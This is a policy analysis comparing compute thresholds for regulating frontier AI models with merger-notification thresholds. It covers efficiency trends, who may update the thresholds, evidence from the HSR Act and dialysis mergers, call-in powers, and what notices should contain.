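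Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026). American national income, measured in dollars, grew about five and a half times between 1976 and 2000. The largest training runs outgrow a fixed compute threshold by the same factor in little more than a year.

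A regulator could handle the speed of change by updating the threshold more often, but deciding whether to raise or lower a compute threshold is harder. When prices rise, raising a merger threshold both limits the number of filings and keeps the rule aimed at deals of the same real size. With compute, those two aims conflict. The threshold has to rise to keep covering only the largest training runs, but it has to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities, because better methods and data let developers reach those abilities with less compute.

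Let *g* be the yearly growth of the largest runs and *e* the yearly gain in efficiency. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the two thresholds after *t* years are:

- Following the largest runs: 10^26 × *g*^*t*
- Holding ability constant: 10^26 ÷ *e*^*t*

The first is larger than the second by a factor of (*g* × *e*)^*t*. Studies from around 2024 commonly used growth of 4.5 times a year and an efficiency gain of 3 times a year. After two years, those rates give about 2 × 10^27 for the first and 1.1 × 10^25 for the second, a ratio of about 180. More recent estimates of 5 for growth and 10 for efficiency give 2.5 × 10^27 and 10^24, a ratio of 2,500.

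A regulator who leaves the threshold at 10^26 for those two years makes both mistakes. Developers have to report models trained with only 4 percent of the compute used at the new frontier. They can also use a hundredth of the original compute to match the models that first crossed the threshold, without having to report anything.

### How fast training methods improve

The estimate of fivefold annual growth is fairly solid. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts growth at about fivefold a year. If that growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today, according to the report's calculations.

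The efficiency gain is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveys estimates ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

One way to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and compare how much they used. But developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, so each trend rests on only a handful of models. One such calculation produced an absurd efficiency gain of 30,000 times a year.

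Another way is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, ability and time are related. In an earlier paper, Ho assumed that all developers used equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

The high estimate of about 60 times a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It measures a separate trend for each level of ability, then averages the trends using weights the author chose by judgment. At the cautious end, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with a small model OpenAI released five years later. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer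 one does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. A trend fitted to models like these implies a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) complicates all these figures. It compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Ho reports that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work this way, much of the measured progress came from making training runs larger, and a developer with little compute benefits less from the same discoveries.

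This would make a falling threshold less urgent, because small runs would catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest, and efficiency gains would slow down when compute growth does. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23, which is still a thousandth of the American threshold. Ho also thinks better training data, including synthetic data, explains a large part of the progress, and those gains may well be available to small developers.

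The table shows how much depends on the estimate. In each row the largest runs grow fivefold a year, so a threshold that rises with them reaches 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after two years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Threshold that holds ability constant after two years | Gap between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 100 times |
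| 10 | Ho's best guess | 10^24 FLOP | 2,500 times |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 62,500 times |
| 60 | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 90,000 times |

A government agency publishes GNP by a settled method, and companies accept the figure even when it costs them money. No comparable figure exists for training efficiency. Two careful researchers could estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 and a factor of 50 per year, and thresholds based on their estimates would differ by a factor of 25 after one year. A legislature that wants the threshold to fall as efficiency improves will have to rely on someone's judgment about particular models.

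A falling threshold would eventually stop being useful. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, but adds that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card was enough. Suppose such a card performs 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. For a year on that card to match a 10^26 FLOP run today, training would have to become about 32,000 times more efficient. That would take four and a half years at Ho's best guess and fifteen at the low end of the range, or longer if the gains are smaller for small runs.

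### How many models cross the present thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train. It listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. The true number must be higher now, because the list stops in mid-2025 and developers have released many large models since then. The list also counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

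Only nine of the 33 models have what the group calls a high-precision estimate. Where developers published too little, the group often estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models with known compute. For eight models it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they must be above the threshold. A regulator that received notices would have much better data for deciding where to set the threshold.

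Of the 25 models with a figure, only two are above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the American threshold covered very few models in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Under different assumptions about investment and the number of developers, the 2027 figure is about 10 or about 80. For the lower European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

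Someone has to evaluate these models, or at least read what their developers write about them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If the unit stayed that size, there would be between three and eight models per staff member under the 2028 forecast.

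A fixed threshold also becomes cheaper to cross. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices fall to match, the 10^26 FLOP that Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million in 2024 now cost a little over $30 million and will cost about $6 million in 2030. At that price, the threshold would no longer exclude small companies.

### Who may change the number

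Article 51(3) of the AI Act leaves the decision to the European Commission, which "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. At the present rate, the largest training runs grow by half in that time.

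The article mentions two developments that might justify a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because developers can afford larger runs. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports raising the threshold, since it describes the purpose of an update as continuing "to single out the most advanced models".

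France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French developer Mistral, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both. Bertuzzi adds that experts including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so the case for one doesn't rest only on national interest.

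The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from a wider reform of the EU's digital rules. The AI part of that reform passed in May 2026 and postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold in April 2026. By May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described it as "currently under review". The Commission's AI Office was still gathering evidence in November, when it presented a survey of technological developments to the Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission does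 not appear to have adopted a new figure.

The JRC study, which gives its authors' views rather than the Commission's, recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how capable recent models have become, and how much less compute developers need. The compute used in the largest runs roughly doubles in six months, so each review would have to set a threshold that would still work until the next one.

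Erben and colleagues prefer a higher threshold and would lower it only as a last resort. They have two main reasons for this preference. Regulators can evaluate only so many models, and a lower threshold would bring in older ones that probably pose little risk. They also argue that a given ability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance by using other AI models for defense. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use similar tools to find and fix weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since developing vaccines and building up disease surveillance takes years.

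Raising the threshold once would not help for long. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs increase tenfold in about seventeen months. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 and projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which suggests a similar interval. Those 30 models would already be more than Erben and colleagues want to catch.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year from 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. Those changes take effect only if the legislature passes an amendment. This is better than waiting 24 years, but the process could easily take another year, during which the largest training runs would grow fivefold.

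The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official change the thresholds by regulation, but apparently only upwards. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions a power to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The difference is defensible, because raising a threshold frees companies from duties, while lowering it imposes duties on companies that Congress chose to leave out. But if tests showed that models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the official could not extend the bill's reporting duties to those models, and Congress would have to pass another law.

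### Tying the threshold to the largest training runs

A legislature could avoid repeated reviews by tying the threshold to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The number of models above this threshold would probably grow much more slowly than the number above a fixed one. Epoch AI's central projection is that 11 notable models released in 2030 will exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute. Its low and high scenarios give 3 and 56, so even this rule doesn't guarantee a steady workload.

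A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run is hard to update, mainly because developers have stopped publishing their compute figures. The largest run that Epoch AI can document is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, which is below the present American threshold. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the biggest is now around 5 × 10^27, and the threshold should be 5 × 10^26. Growth may also have slowed, as Ho notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much increase in training compute.

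Confidential reports to the regulator would fill that gap, but they would also let companies influence the threshold. Suppose the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP and four rivals are each training models with 4 × 10^26, all above a threshold of 10^26. One developer then completes a run of 5 × 10^27. The threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and all four rivals drop below it, although their models are as capable as before. A company with allies among the smaller developers might even have a reason to overstate its compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among frontier models, which no single company can move so easily. The geometric mean of the five largest reported runs would serve the same purpose and be simple to calculate.

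An index of this kind suits expensive duties, such as outside evaluation, because it limits how many models need them. It is much less suitable for deciding who has to file a report, because a notice of a few pages takes little time to write or read. If Epoch AI's central projection is right, an authority that kept its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP would have around 200 models to track by 2030. It could read every notice and examine only the models that worried it. Developers would also know years in advance whether they had to report.

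The authority should be able to raise that reporting threshold, and also to lower it if there is evidence that smaller models have become dangerous. It would have to be selective about lowering it, because a much lower threshold would cover many more models and developers. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and most models that small are of no interest to a safety regulator. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which many start-ups and some university laboratories can afford.

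If the heavier duties follow an index, the law must specify which threshold applies to a run under way when the threshold changes. The HSR Act uses the threshold in force when the deal closes. That works when the threshold moves by 6 percent a year, but one that follows the frontier would more than double during a six-month training run. A developer could begin a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in June, when the threshold was 10^26, and finish it in December, when the threshold was 2.2 × 10^26. Under the merger rule, the model would be exempt before anyone had evaluated it. Using the threshold in force on the day training begins would prevent this and let the developer know its duties before paying for the chips.

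## Harmful cases below the threshold

A size threshold is based on the assumption that the cases below it are mostly harmless. Economists could test this for mergers after the lower HSR threshold rose to $50 million in 2001 and companies no longer had to report a large group of deals. Within that group, competitors began to merge more often and the agencies almost stopped investigating. In dialysis, the industry with the most detailed evidence, patients of the merged companies fared worse.

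### What changed in 2001

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the change using about 57,000 American mergers from 1994 to 2011. To separate its effect from a market-wide fall in mergers at about the same time, he compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies had to report both before and after it. He also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers, since competitors gain the most from escaping review.

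An invented example shows why he needed both comparisons. Suppose that after 2001, mergers between competitors rose by 10 percent among the newly exempt deals, while other mergers of that size fell by 20 percent. A general shift towards small deals can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both kinds of merger. Suppose also that both kinds fell by 20 percent among the larger deals. Then a general wave of mergers between competitors can't explain the difference either, because it would have affected larger deals too. The exemption is therefore the most likely cause.

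Wollmann reports in a later paper that notifications fell by 70 percent after the change and that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by about 90 percent. The second figure is partly an estimate because he had no FTC count of investigations into unreported deals and doubled the Justice Department's count instead, as he explains in the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

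Competitors completed about 324 more mergers a year than would otherwise have been expected. Leaving out software companies hardly changed that estimate, and neither did leaving out every deal above $150 million to make the comparison group more similar. Over ten years, the extra mergers involved more than $50 billion of output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

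Before 2001, the agencies had blocked only about 13 mergers a year, so they would not have stopped most of the extra deals individually. Wollmann concludes that competitors would not have attempted these deals if they had expected scrutiny. A notification rule may therefore deter many more mergers than the agencies challenge, and agency statistics do not include the deterred mergers.

### Whether the extra mergers did harm

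In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but argues that Wollmann's study does not show any harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code. Such a code can cover every funeral home in the country, although a funeral home in Ohio does not compete with one in Texas. Stapp cites research on price-fixing cases that looked at 19 codes thought to match real markets well. For 16 of them, the industry was at least ten times as large as the market in the price-fixing case.

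Stapp also suggests that companies may have made more small deals because the exemption spared them expense and uncertainty. The filing fee can't explain much, since it was only $45,000 and companies that weren't competitors saved it too. But competitors also avoided the risk of a long investigation, even when officials would eventually have cleared the merger. Wollmann wrote that his findings did not show which threshold was best. The 2001 change is strong evidence that notification deters mergers, but we can't tell from it how many of the deterred mergers would have been harmful.

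*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) covers a longer period, comparing industries in which the 2001 change exempted many deals with industries in which it exempted few over two decades. It finds that the change went together with more purchases by serial buyers and more deals within the same industry, particularly in services. It also finds a shift towards larger recorded deals, which is not what one would expect if companies had simply made more small ones. Part of that shift could be due to companies no longer publishing the value of small deals. Much else changed in American industries over those twenty years, so these patterns support Wollmann's findings but don't settle the question of harm.

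### Dialysis clinics

To measure harm, an economist needs an industry with clear local markets and good data on what customers received, and dialysis has both. Patients whose kidneys have failed need treatment several times a week, so they use a clinic near home. Medicare sets most prices, which means clinics compete on quality. Government records show which patients went to hospital or died.

*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) covers more than 4,300 purchases of individual clinics between 1996 and 2017, about half of which were exempt from reporting. A clinic was worth only about $4 million, so whether its purchase had to be reported depended mostly on how many clinics were in the deal. When the threshold was $75 million, a buyer would have had to report buying a chain of 20 clinics but not a chain of 18.

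Wollmann measured each purchase by how much it would increase concentration, using an index that is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If two clinics each have 50% of the patients in a town, the index is 50² + 50², or 5,000. If one buys the other, the index rises to 100², or 10,000. Under the guidelines at the time, American regulators presumed that an increase of more than 200 points in an already concentrated market was likely to be harmful.

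The FTC's response to reported purchases closely followed this measure. It almost never intervened when the buyer had no clinic nearby, but it made companies sell a clinic in nearly 75 percent of cases where the index would have risen by about 2,000 points. It did almost nothing about exempt purchases, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly, although it had the same legal power over both groups. An early abstract, *How to Get Away With Merger* (2019), attributes most of the rise in local concentration over two decades to the exempt deals.

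Patients were worse off after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration. Survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share of patients who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 percent, according to Wollmann's summary of the final version of *How to Get Away with Merger*. Among reported purchases, quality did not depend on how much the original proposal would have increased concentration, presumably because the FTC had made the companies sell the clinics that would have reduced competition.

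Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger in those years would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the FTC about $10 million. The benefit estimate comes from a model and depends on the dollar value he assigns to a year of life, and the cost estimate leaves out what companies would have spent on filings. But even if reporting each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had cost the buyer $100,000, the total would have been $200 million, less than a tenth of the estimated benefits.

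Harm from mergers is unusually likely to show up in dialysis, because the patients are very ill and new clinics open slowly. Mergers of small software firms or restaurants may do much less damage. The finding about enforcement probably applies more widely, since an agency that doesn't hear about the sale of a dialysis clinic is unlikely to hear about similarly small sales in other industries.

### Buying a drug to stop its development

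Small deals can also remove competitors before they have anything to sell. Questcor had the only drug of its kind for a rare form of infant seizures. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a potential rival, Synacthen, and did not develop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for the same pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if the buyer had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way.

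Buyers continued overlapping projects at a rate of 13.4 percent a year, compared with 17.5 percent for other acquired projects. To estimate how many companies bought a project only to end it, the economists assumed that such buyers never continued development and that all others continued at the normal rate. If *v* is the share of overlapping purchases made to end a project, then:

13.4% = (1 − *v*) × 17.5%, so *v* ≈ 23.4%

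Overlapping projects made up 22.7 percent of all acquired projects, so about 5.3 percent of acquisitions, or 46 a year, were "killer acquisitions". A different assumption about the normal rate gives 7.4 percent, or 63 a year.

These purchases were common just below the HSR threshold. Because young drug companies own few assets, the threshold that applied was usually the higher one, which was $200 million plus indexing at the time. Deals for overlapping projects clustered just under it, while other drug deals did not. Only 1.8 percent of projects in deals just below the threshold reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent just above it. The economists found no similar gap at an invented threshold of $150 million, so the slightly lower deal prices don't explain the difference.

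Few deals fall so close to the threshold, and the study does not show that banning such purchases would benefit society. The hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start drug companies. But asking companies to report these purchases is much easier to justify, because an official who reads the report can still allow the deal.

### How authorities reach small deals

American agencies may sue over a merger of any size, but the dialysis study shows that this power helps little when they don't know about the merger. Elsewhere, some authorities apply general competition law after a merger is complete. France fined the medical booking company Doctolib €4.7 million for abusing its dominance, including a symbolic sum for buying its main rival in 2018, according to A&O Shearman's *Driving uncertainty*. A symbolic fine imposed six or seven years after a purchase is unlikely to deter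 other companies.

Many European countries have therefore introduced a call-in power, which lets an authority order companies to notify a merger that falls below the threshold. Italy's authority can use it within six months of a deal's completion if it sees a concrete risk to competition. The deal must also meet one of Italy's usual turnover tests, or the companies must have more than €5 billion in combined worldwide turnover. Denmark requires at least 50 million kroner in combined Danish turnover. Sweden requires special reasons and more than 1 billion kronor in combined Swedish turnover. Companies there can also notify voluntarily if they want certainty.

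MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that a conference speaker counted nine EU countries with such powers and another twelve due to get them. Italy had called in ten deals since 2023, according to A&O Shearman. Two ended with remedies, and the companies abandoned one other. That is a high rate compared with ordinary filings, as one would expect if officials choose their cases well. But most of the deals they called in needed no correction.

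China's authority used such a power to call in the $35 billion merger of Synopsys and Ansys, which was below the Chinese thresholds despite its price, and cleared it only with conditions. It also ordered two Chinese drug companies to undo a merger they had completed six years earlier. A company can't plan around a risk that lasts that long, and its managers have to separate businesses they have already combined, which premerger notification was supposed to prevent.

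Some authorities instead place a reporting duty on a particular company or industry. In 2025 Germany's Federal Cartel Office ordered the Rethmann Group to notify it of future purchases in household waste collection. The office can issue such orders after studying a whole industry, and they last three years. Australia requires the major supermarkets to notify most acquisitions, whatever their size. Under these duties companies know exactly what to report, and the duties suit markets where one buyer keeps making small purchases. But officials must already know which companies to watch, as with the EU's digital gatekeepers.

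### Illumina and Grail

The European Commission tried to reach small deals through Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer a merger to the Commission even if it falls below the EU thresholds. Lawmakers wrote the article mainly for countries that had no merger law of their own, such as the Netherlands at the time. For years the Commission discouraged referrals from countries that had a merger law but could not review the deal under it, but in 2021 it began to invite these referrals.

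Its first case was the agreement by Illumina, the leading maker of DNA sequencing machines, to buy Grail for about $8 billion. Grail was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer and had no sales in Europe, so the companies did not have to notify the deal anywhere in the EU. The Commission worried that Illumina would favour Grail over rival test developers, who also depended on Illumina's machines. France referred the deal to the Commission, five other countries joined the request, and the Commission accepted it.

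Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 while the Commission was still investigating. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million for closing early and ordered it to give up Grail. A lower EU court had meanwhile upheld the Commission's power to take the case.

On 3 September 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that the Commission may not encourage or accept such referrals from national regulators that lack the power to examine the deal under their own laws, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition*. The court annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the case. The Commission then withdrew its later decisions against Illumina and its 2021 guidance, according to the law firm Weil. Seven national authorities also withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Illumina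 had already separated from Grail in June 2024, after the FTC had also fought the purchase in the United States.

The Commission may have been right about the danger, but it spent more than three years on a case it had no power to take. If it had asked legislators for a new threshold in 2021, it might have had one by the time it lost the case.

The European Commission now relies on countries that have call-in powers. In 2024 Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the AI start-up Run:ai and referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it. Nvidia sued anyway. In the official notice of its case on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it objects to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". At a hearing in March 2026, judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t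 appeal Italian call-in*).

### Designating an AI model below 10^25 FLOP

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high-impact capabilities". Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, capability test results, and number of users. The Commission can add to or update these criteria by delegated act.

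The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission makes the decision. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, so a developer could normally see which models the Commission had designated.

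This power seems to suit models like DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for R1's base model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. With later training included, the total was probably around 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. Yet in January 2025 R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best available models, on several mathematics and programming tests. A distilled model could also qualify if its capabilities were close enough to those of the large model that generated its training data.

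But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. As the best models improve, a smaller model has to be better to qualify. Suppose a leading model of 2026 can give serious help to someone planning a biological attack, and a developer distils the same ability into a small model in 2028. The small model would be just as dangerous, but by then it might be far behind the most advanced models. The Commission would have to rely on the model's impact instead, which is hard to show when few people use it.

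Evo 2, a specialised model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences and can generate new ones. Its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of training DNA imply that training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the threshold that President Biden's executive order set for biological models. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because of the risk of misuse, but another developer might include them.

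The Commission probably could not designate such a model, because it can designate only general-purpose models, which must be able to do "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that reads and writes DNA can't answer a letter or write a program. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but as a feature of a general-purpose model. If the Commission stretched the definition to reach a dangerous biology model, the developer could argue much as Illumina did. Changing the criteria in Annex XIII would not help, because the definition is in the Act itself. Legislators would do better to add a lower threshold for biological models, as the executive order did.

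The Commission is better placed than the FTC was with dialysis clinics, because it can usually see a model once the developer releases it. If the developer publishes the parameters, researchers anywhere can test the model, but by then others may have copied it. A model that a company uses only internally may never come to the Commission's attention.

### How much certainty to give developers

A developer can compare its planned compute with 10^25 FLOP before it buys any chips, but it can't know whether the Commission will later judge its model equivalent to the most advanced ones. This uncertainty is more serious than it is in merger control. Most companies can carry on after a called-in merger has been reviewed once, but the developer of a designated model has to meet all the systemic-risk duties for as long as the designation lasts. It may ask for a reassessment only after six months, and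 only for new reasons. If it thinks the Commission misread the original evidence, it has to go to court.

A drafter can reduce this burden and keep most of the coverage by separating the two steps, as merger law does. The authority could first require a report on a smaller model and test the model. The heavier duties would apply only if the tests found a dangerous ability. Because a developer called in by mistake would lose only some weeks of staff time, the authority could ask about more models.

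A minimum size, like Denmark's turnover requirement, would protect the smallest developers. With a minimum of 10^24 FLOP, the authority could still call in R1, and Evo 2 as well if the law covered specialised models. But at Ho's best guess for efficiency gains, a developer could match R1 with 4 × 10^23 FLOP after one year. The minimum would have to come down whenever tests found dangerous abilities in smaller models, so developers could rely on it for only a year or two at a time.

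Italy's time limit would work badly for AI models. The effects of a merger are usually foreseeable when it closes, but people may discover a dangerous use for a model long after its release, for example by connecting it to new software. A better way to protect developers is to let them ask in advance, as companies can in Sweden. A developer would describe its model and test results, and if the authority did not call in the model within thirty days, it could do so later only if it had new evidence.

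An order like the one against Rethmann would also help with distilled models. The companies with the largest models are in the best position to make strong small ones, because they can generate as much training data as they want. An authority could require them to report every model, of any size, that they distil from a frontier model, without imposing this duty on anyone else. It would then need the call-in power mainly for outsiders who distil a published model or collect answers from a commercial one.

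## When notice is due and what it must contain

A rule on which training runs developers must report also has to specify when the report is due and what it must contain. Plans may change after an early report, but if the report comes too late, the authority may be unable to prevent what it describes. Merger authorities want companies to report a deal after agreeing to it and before completing it. They have had more trouble deciding what the report must contain, and the American form is still in dispute after almost fifty years.

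### After the agreement and before closing

Under the HSR Act, companies can file once they sign a merger agreement or a letter of intent, a short document setting out the main terms before the lawyers finish the contract. They must also swear that they intend in good faith to complete the deal. These conditions keep officials from spending a month on a deal that is only an idea. The EU's rule is similar.

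A letter of intent can still be vague, so the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2024), which introduced a longer filing form, required companies without a final contract to also submit a term sheet or draft agreement describing the deal in enough detail to review. A court ended that requirement when it set the rule aside in 2026.

Neither system has a general filing deadline. The EU once gave companies a week after signing to file, but dropped that limit in 2004. Merger control doesn't need a deadline because companies cannot close a deal until they have filed and waited, so filing late delays only their own deal. A developer that doesn't have to wait before training loses nothing by reporting late, so an AI rule without a waiting period needs a deadline.

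### Why internal documents matter more than the figures

On the HSR form now in use, each company identifies its ultimate parent, describes the deal and attaches its accounts and the contract. It also lists its American revenue by industry code. If both companies have revenue under the same code, they also state where they do that business. Each company attaches the studies and reports that its officers or directors used to evaluate the deal, if these discuss matters such as competitors, market shares or expected savings.

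The revenue figures give officials only a rough idea of whether two companies compete. In 2007 Whole Foods agreed to buy Wild Oats, another chain of organic supermarkets. Both were much smaller than Kroger or Safeway, which fell under the same industry code. But Whole Foods' chief executive had told the company's directors that the purchase would avoid price wars in several cities and stop a larger supermarket company from using Wild Oats to enter the organic market. The FTC quoted this message when it sued.

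Executives write these documents to decide whether to spend the money, so they have good reason to be accurate about who their competitors are. The documents are less candid now that lawyers warn executives that officials may read them, but a board still needs to know why it should approve a purchase.

### The dispute over the longer form

In 2023 the FTC proposed a much longer form. It estimated that an average filing would take 144 hours to prepare, up from 37, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The final version, adopted in October 2024, left out some of the proposals, including information about employees. It still added about twenty categories of information and an average of 68 hours, for a total of 105. (The Congressional Research Service gives 68 hours as the total, but that is the increase.)

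Companies now had to explain why they wanted the deal and describe where their products competed or where one company supplied the other. They also had to disclose products still in development, more of the people and funds with influence over the merged company, and certain acquisitions from the previous five years. Several of these additions would help officials notice private equity funds buying up small competitors, or a drug company buying a rival that had no sales yet.

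The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, lists the requirements they attacked, including the explanation of the deal, the descriptions of competing products, and documents a company produces in its ordinary business. The form took effect in February 2025 while the case continued. A year later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas set the form aside in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

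The HSR Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the law. The court took this to mean that the benefits of a new requirement must reasonably outweigh its costs. It put the added cost at about $139.3 million a year, or roughly $69,000 for each deal reported in fiscal year 2025. It found that the FTC had not shown that the new form would catch more harmful mergers or save staff time, as the agency expected. The FTC could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The court also noted that 92 percent of reported deals prompt no investigation or further questions, so every company would pay for information that could help with at most 8 percent of deals. It faulted the FTC for not considering cheaper methods, such as voluntary submissions and narrower second requests.

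The 92 percent figure is a weak objection, because officials need information about every deal to find the few that matter. The missing example is a stronger one. An overlooked harmful merger may leave little trace, but the FTC has studied the effects of completed mergers for decades and could have searched for one. The JenaValve case doesn't help the agency either. Neither heart valve had sales to report under an industry code, yet officials noticed the overlap within months, while the old form was in use.

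In *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (March 2026), issued jointly with the Justice Department, the FTC maintains that the old form is inadequate for modern mergers. The agencies ask for the evidence the court found missing: examples of harmful deals that escaped closer review, and the information that would have exposed them. They also ask how much time companies now save by preparing filings with AI tools. If the savings are large, the estimate of 105 hours may already be too high.

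A group of state attorneys general wants the longer form back, with more disclosure about staff hiring deals and serial acquisitions, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules*. Technology trade associations disagree. NetChoice (2026) wants officials to request extra information only for the deals that need it. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) argues that most reported deals are harmless and that the agencies should first show that earlier additions to the form improved their work, for instance by reducing second requests. That test is fair, and the agencies have more than 3,000 filings on the longer form to examine. But the number of second requests also depends on which deals companies propose and who runs the agencies, so simply comparing years would not show whether the longer form helped.

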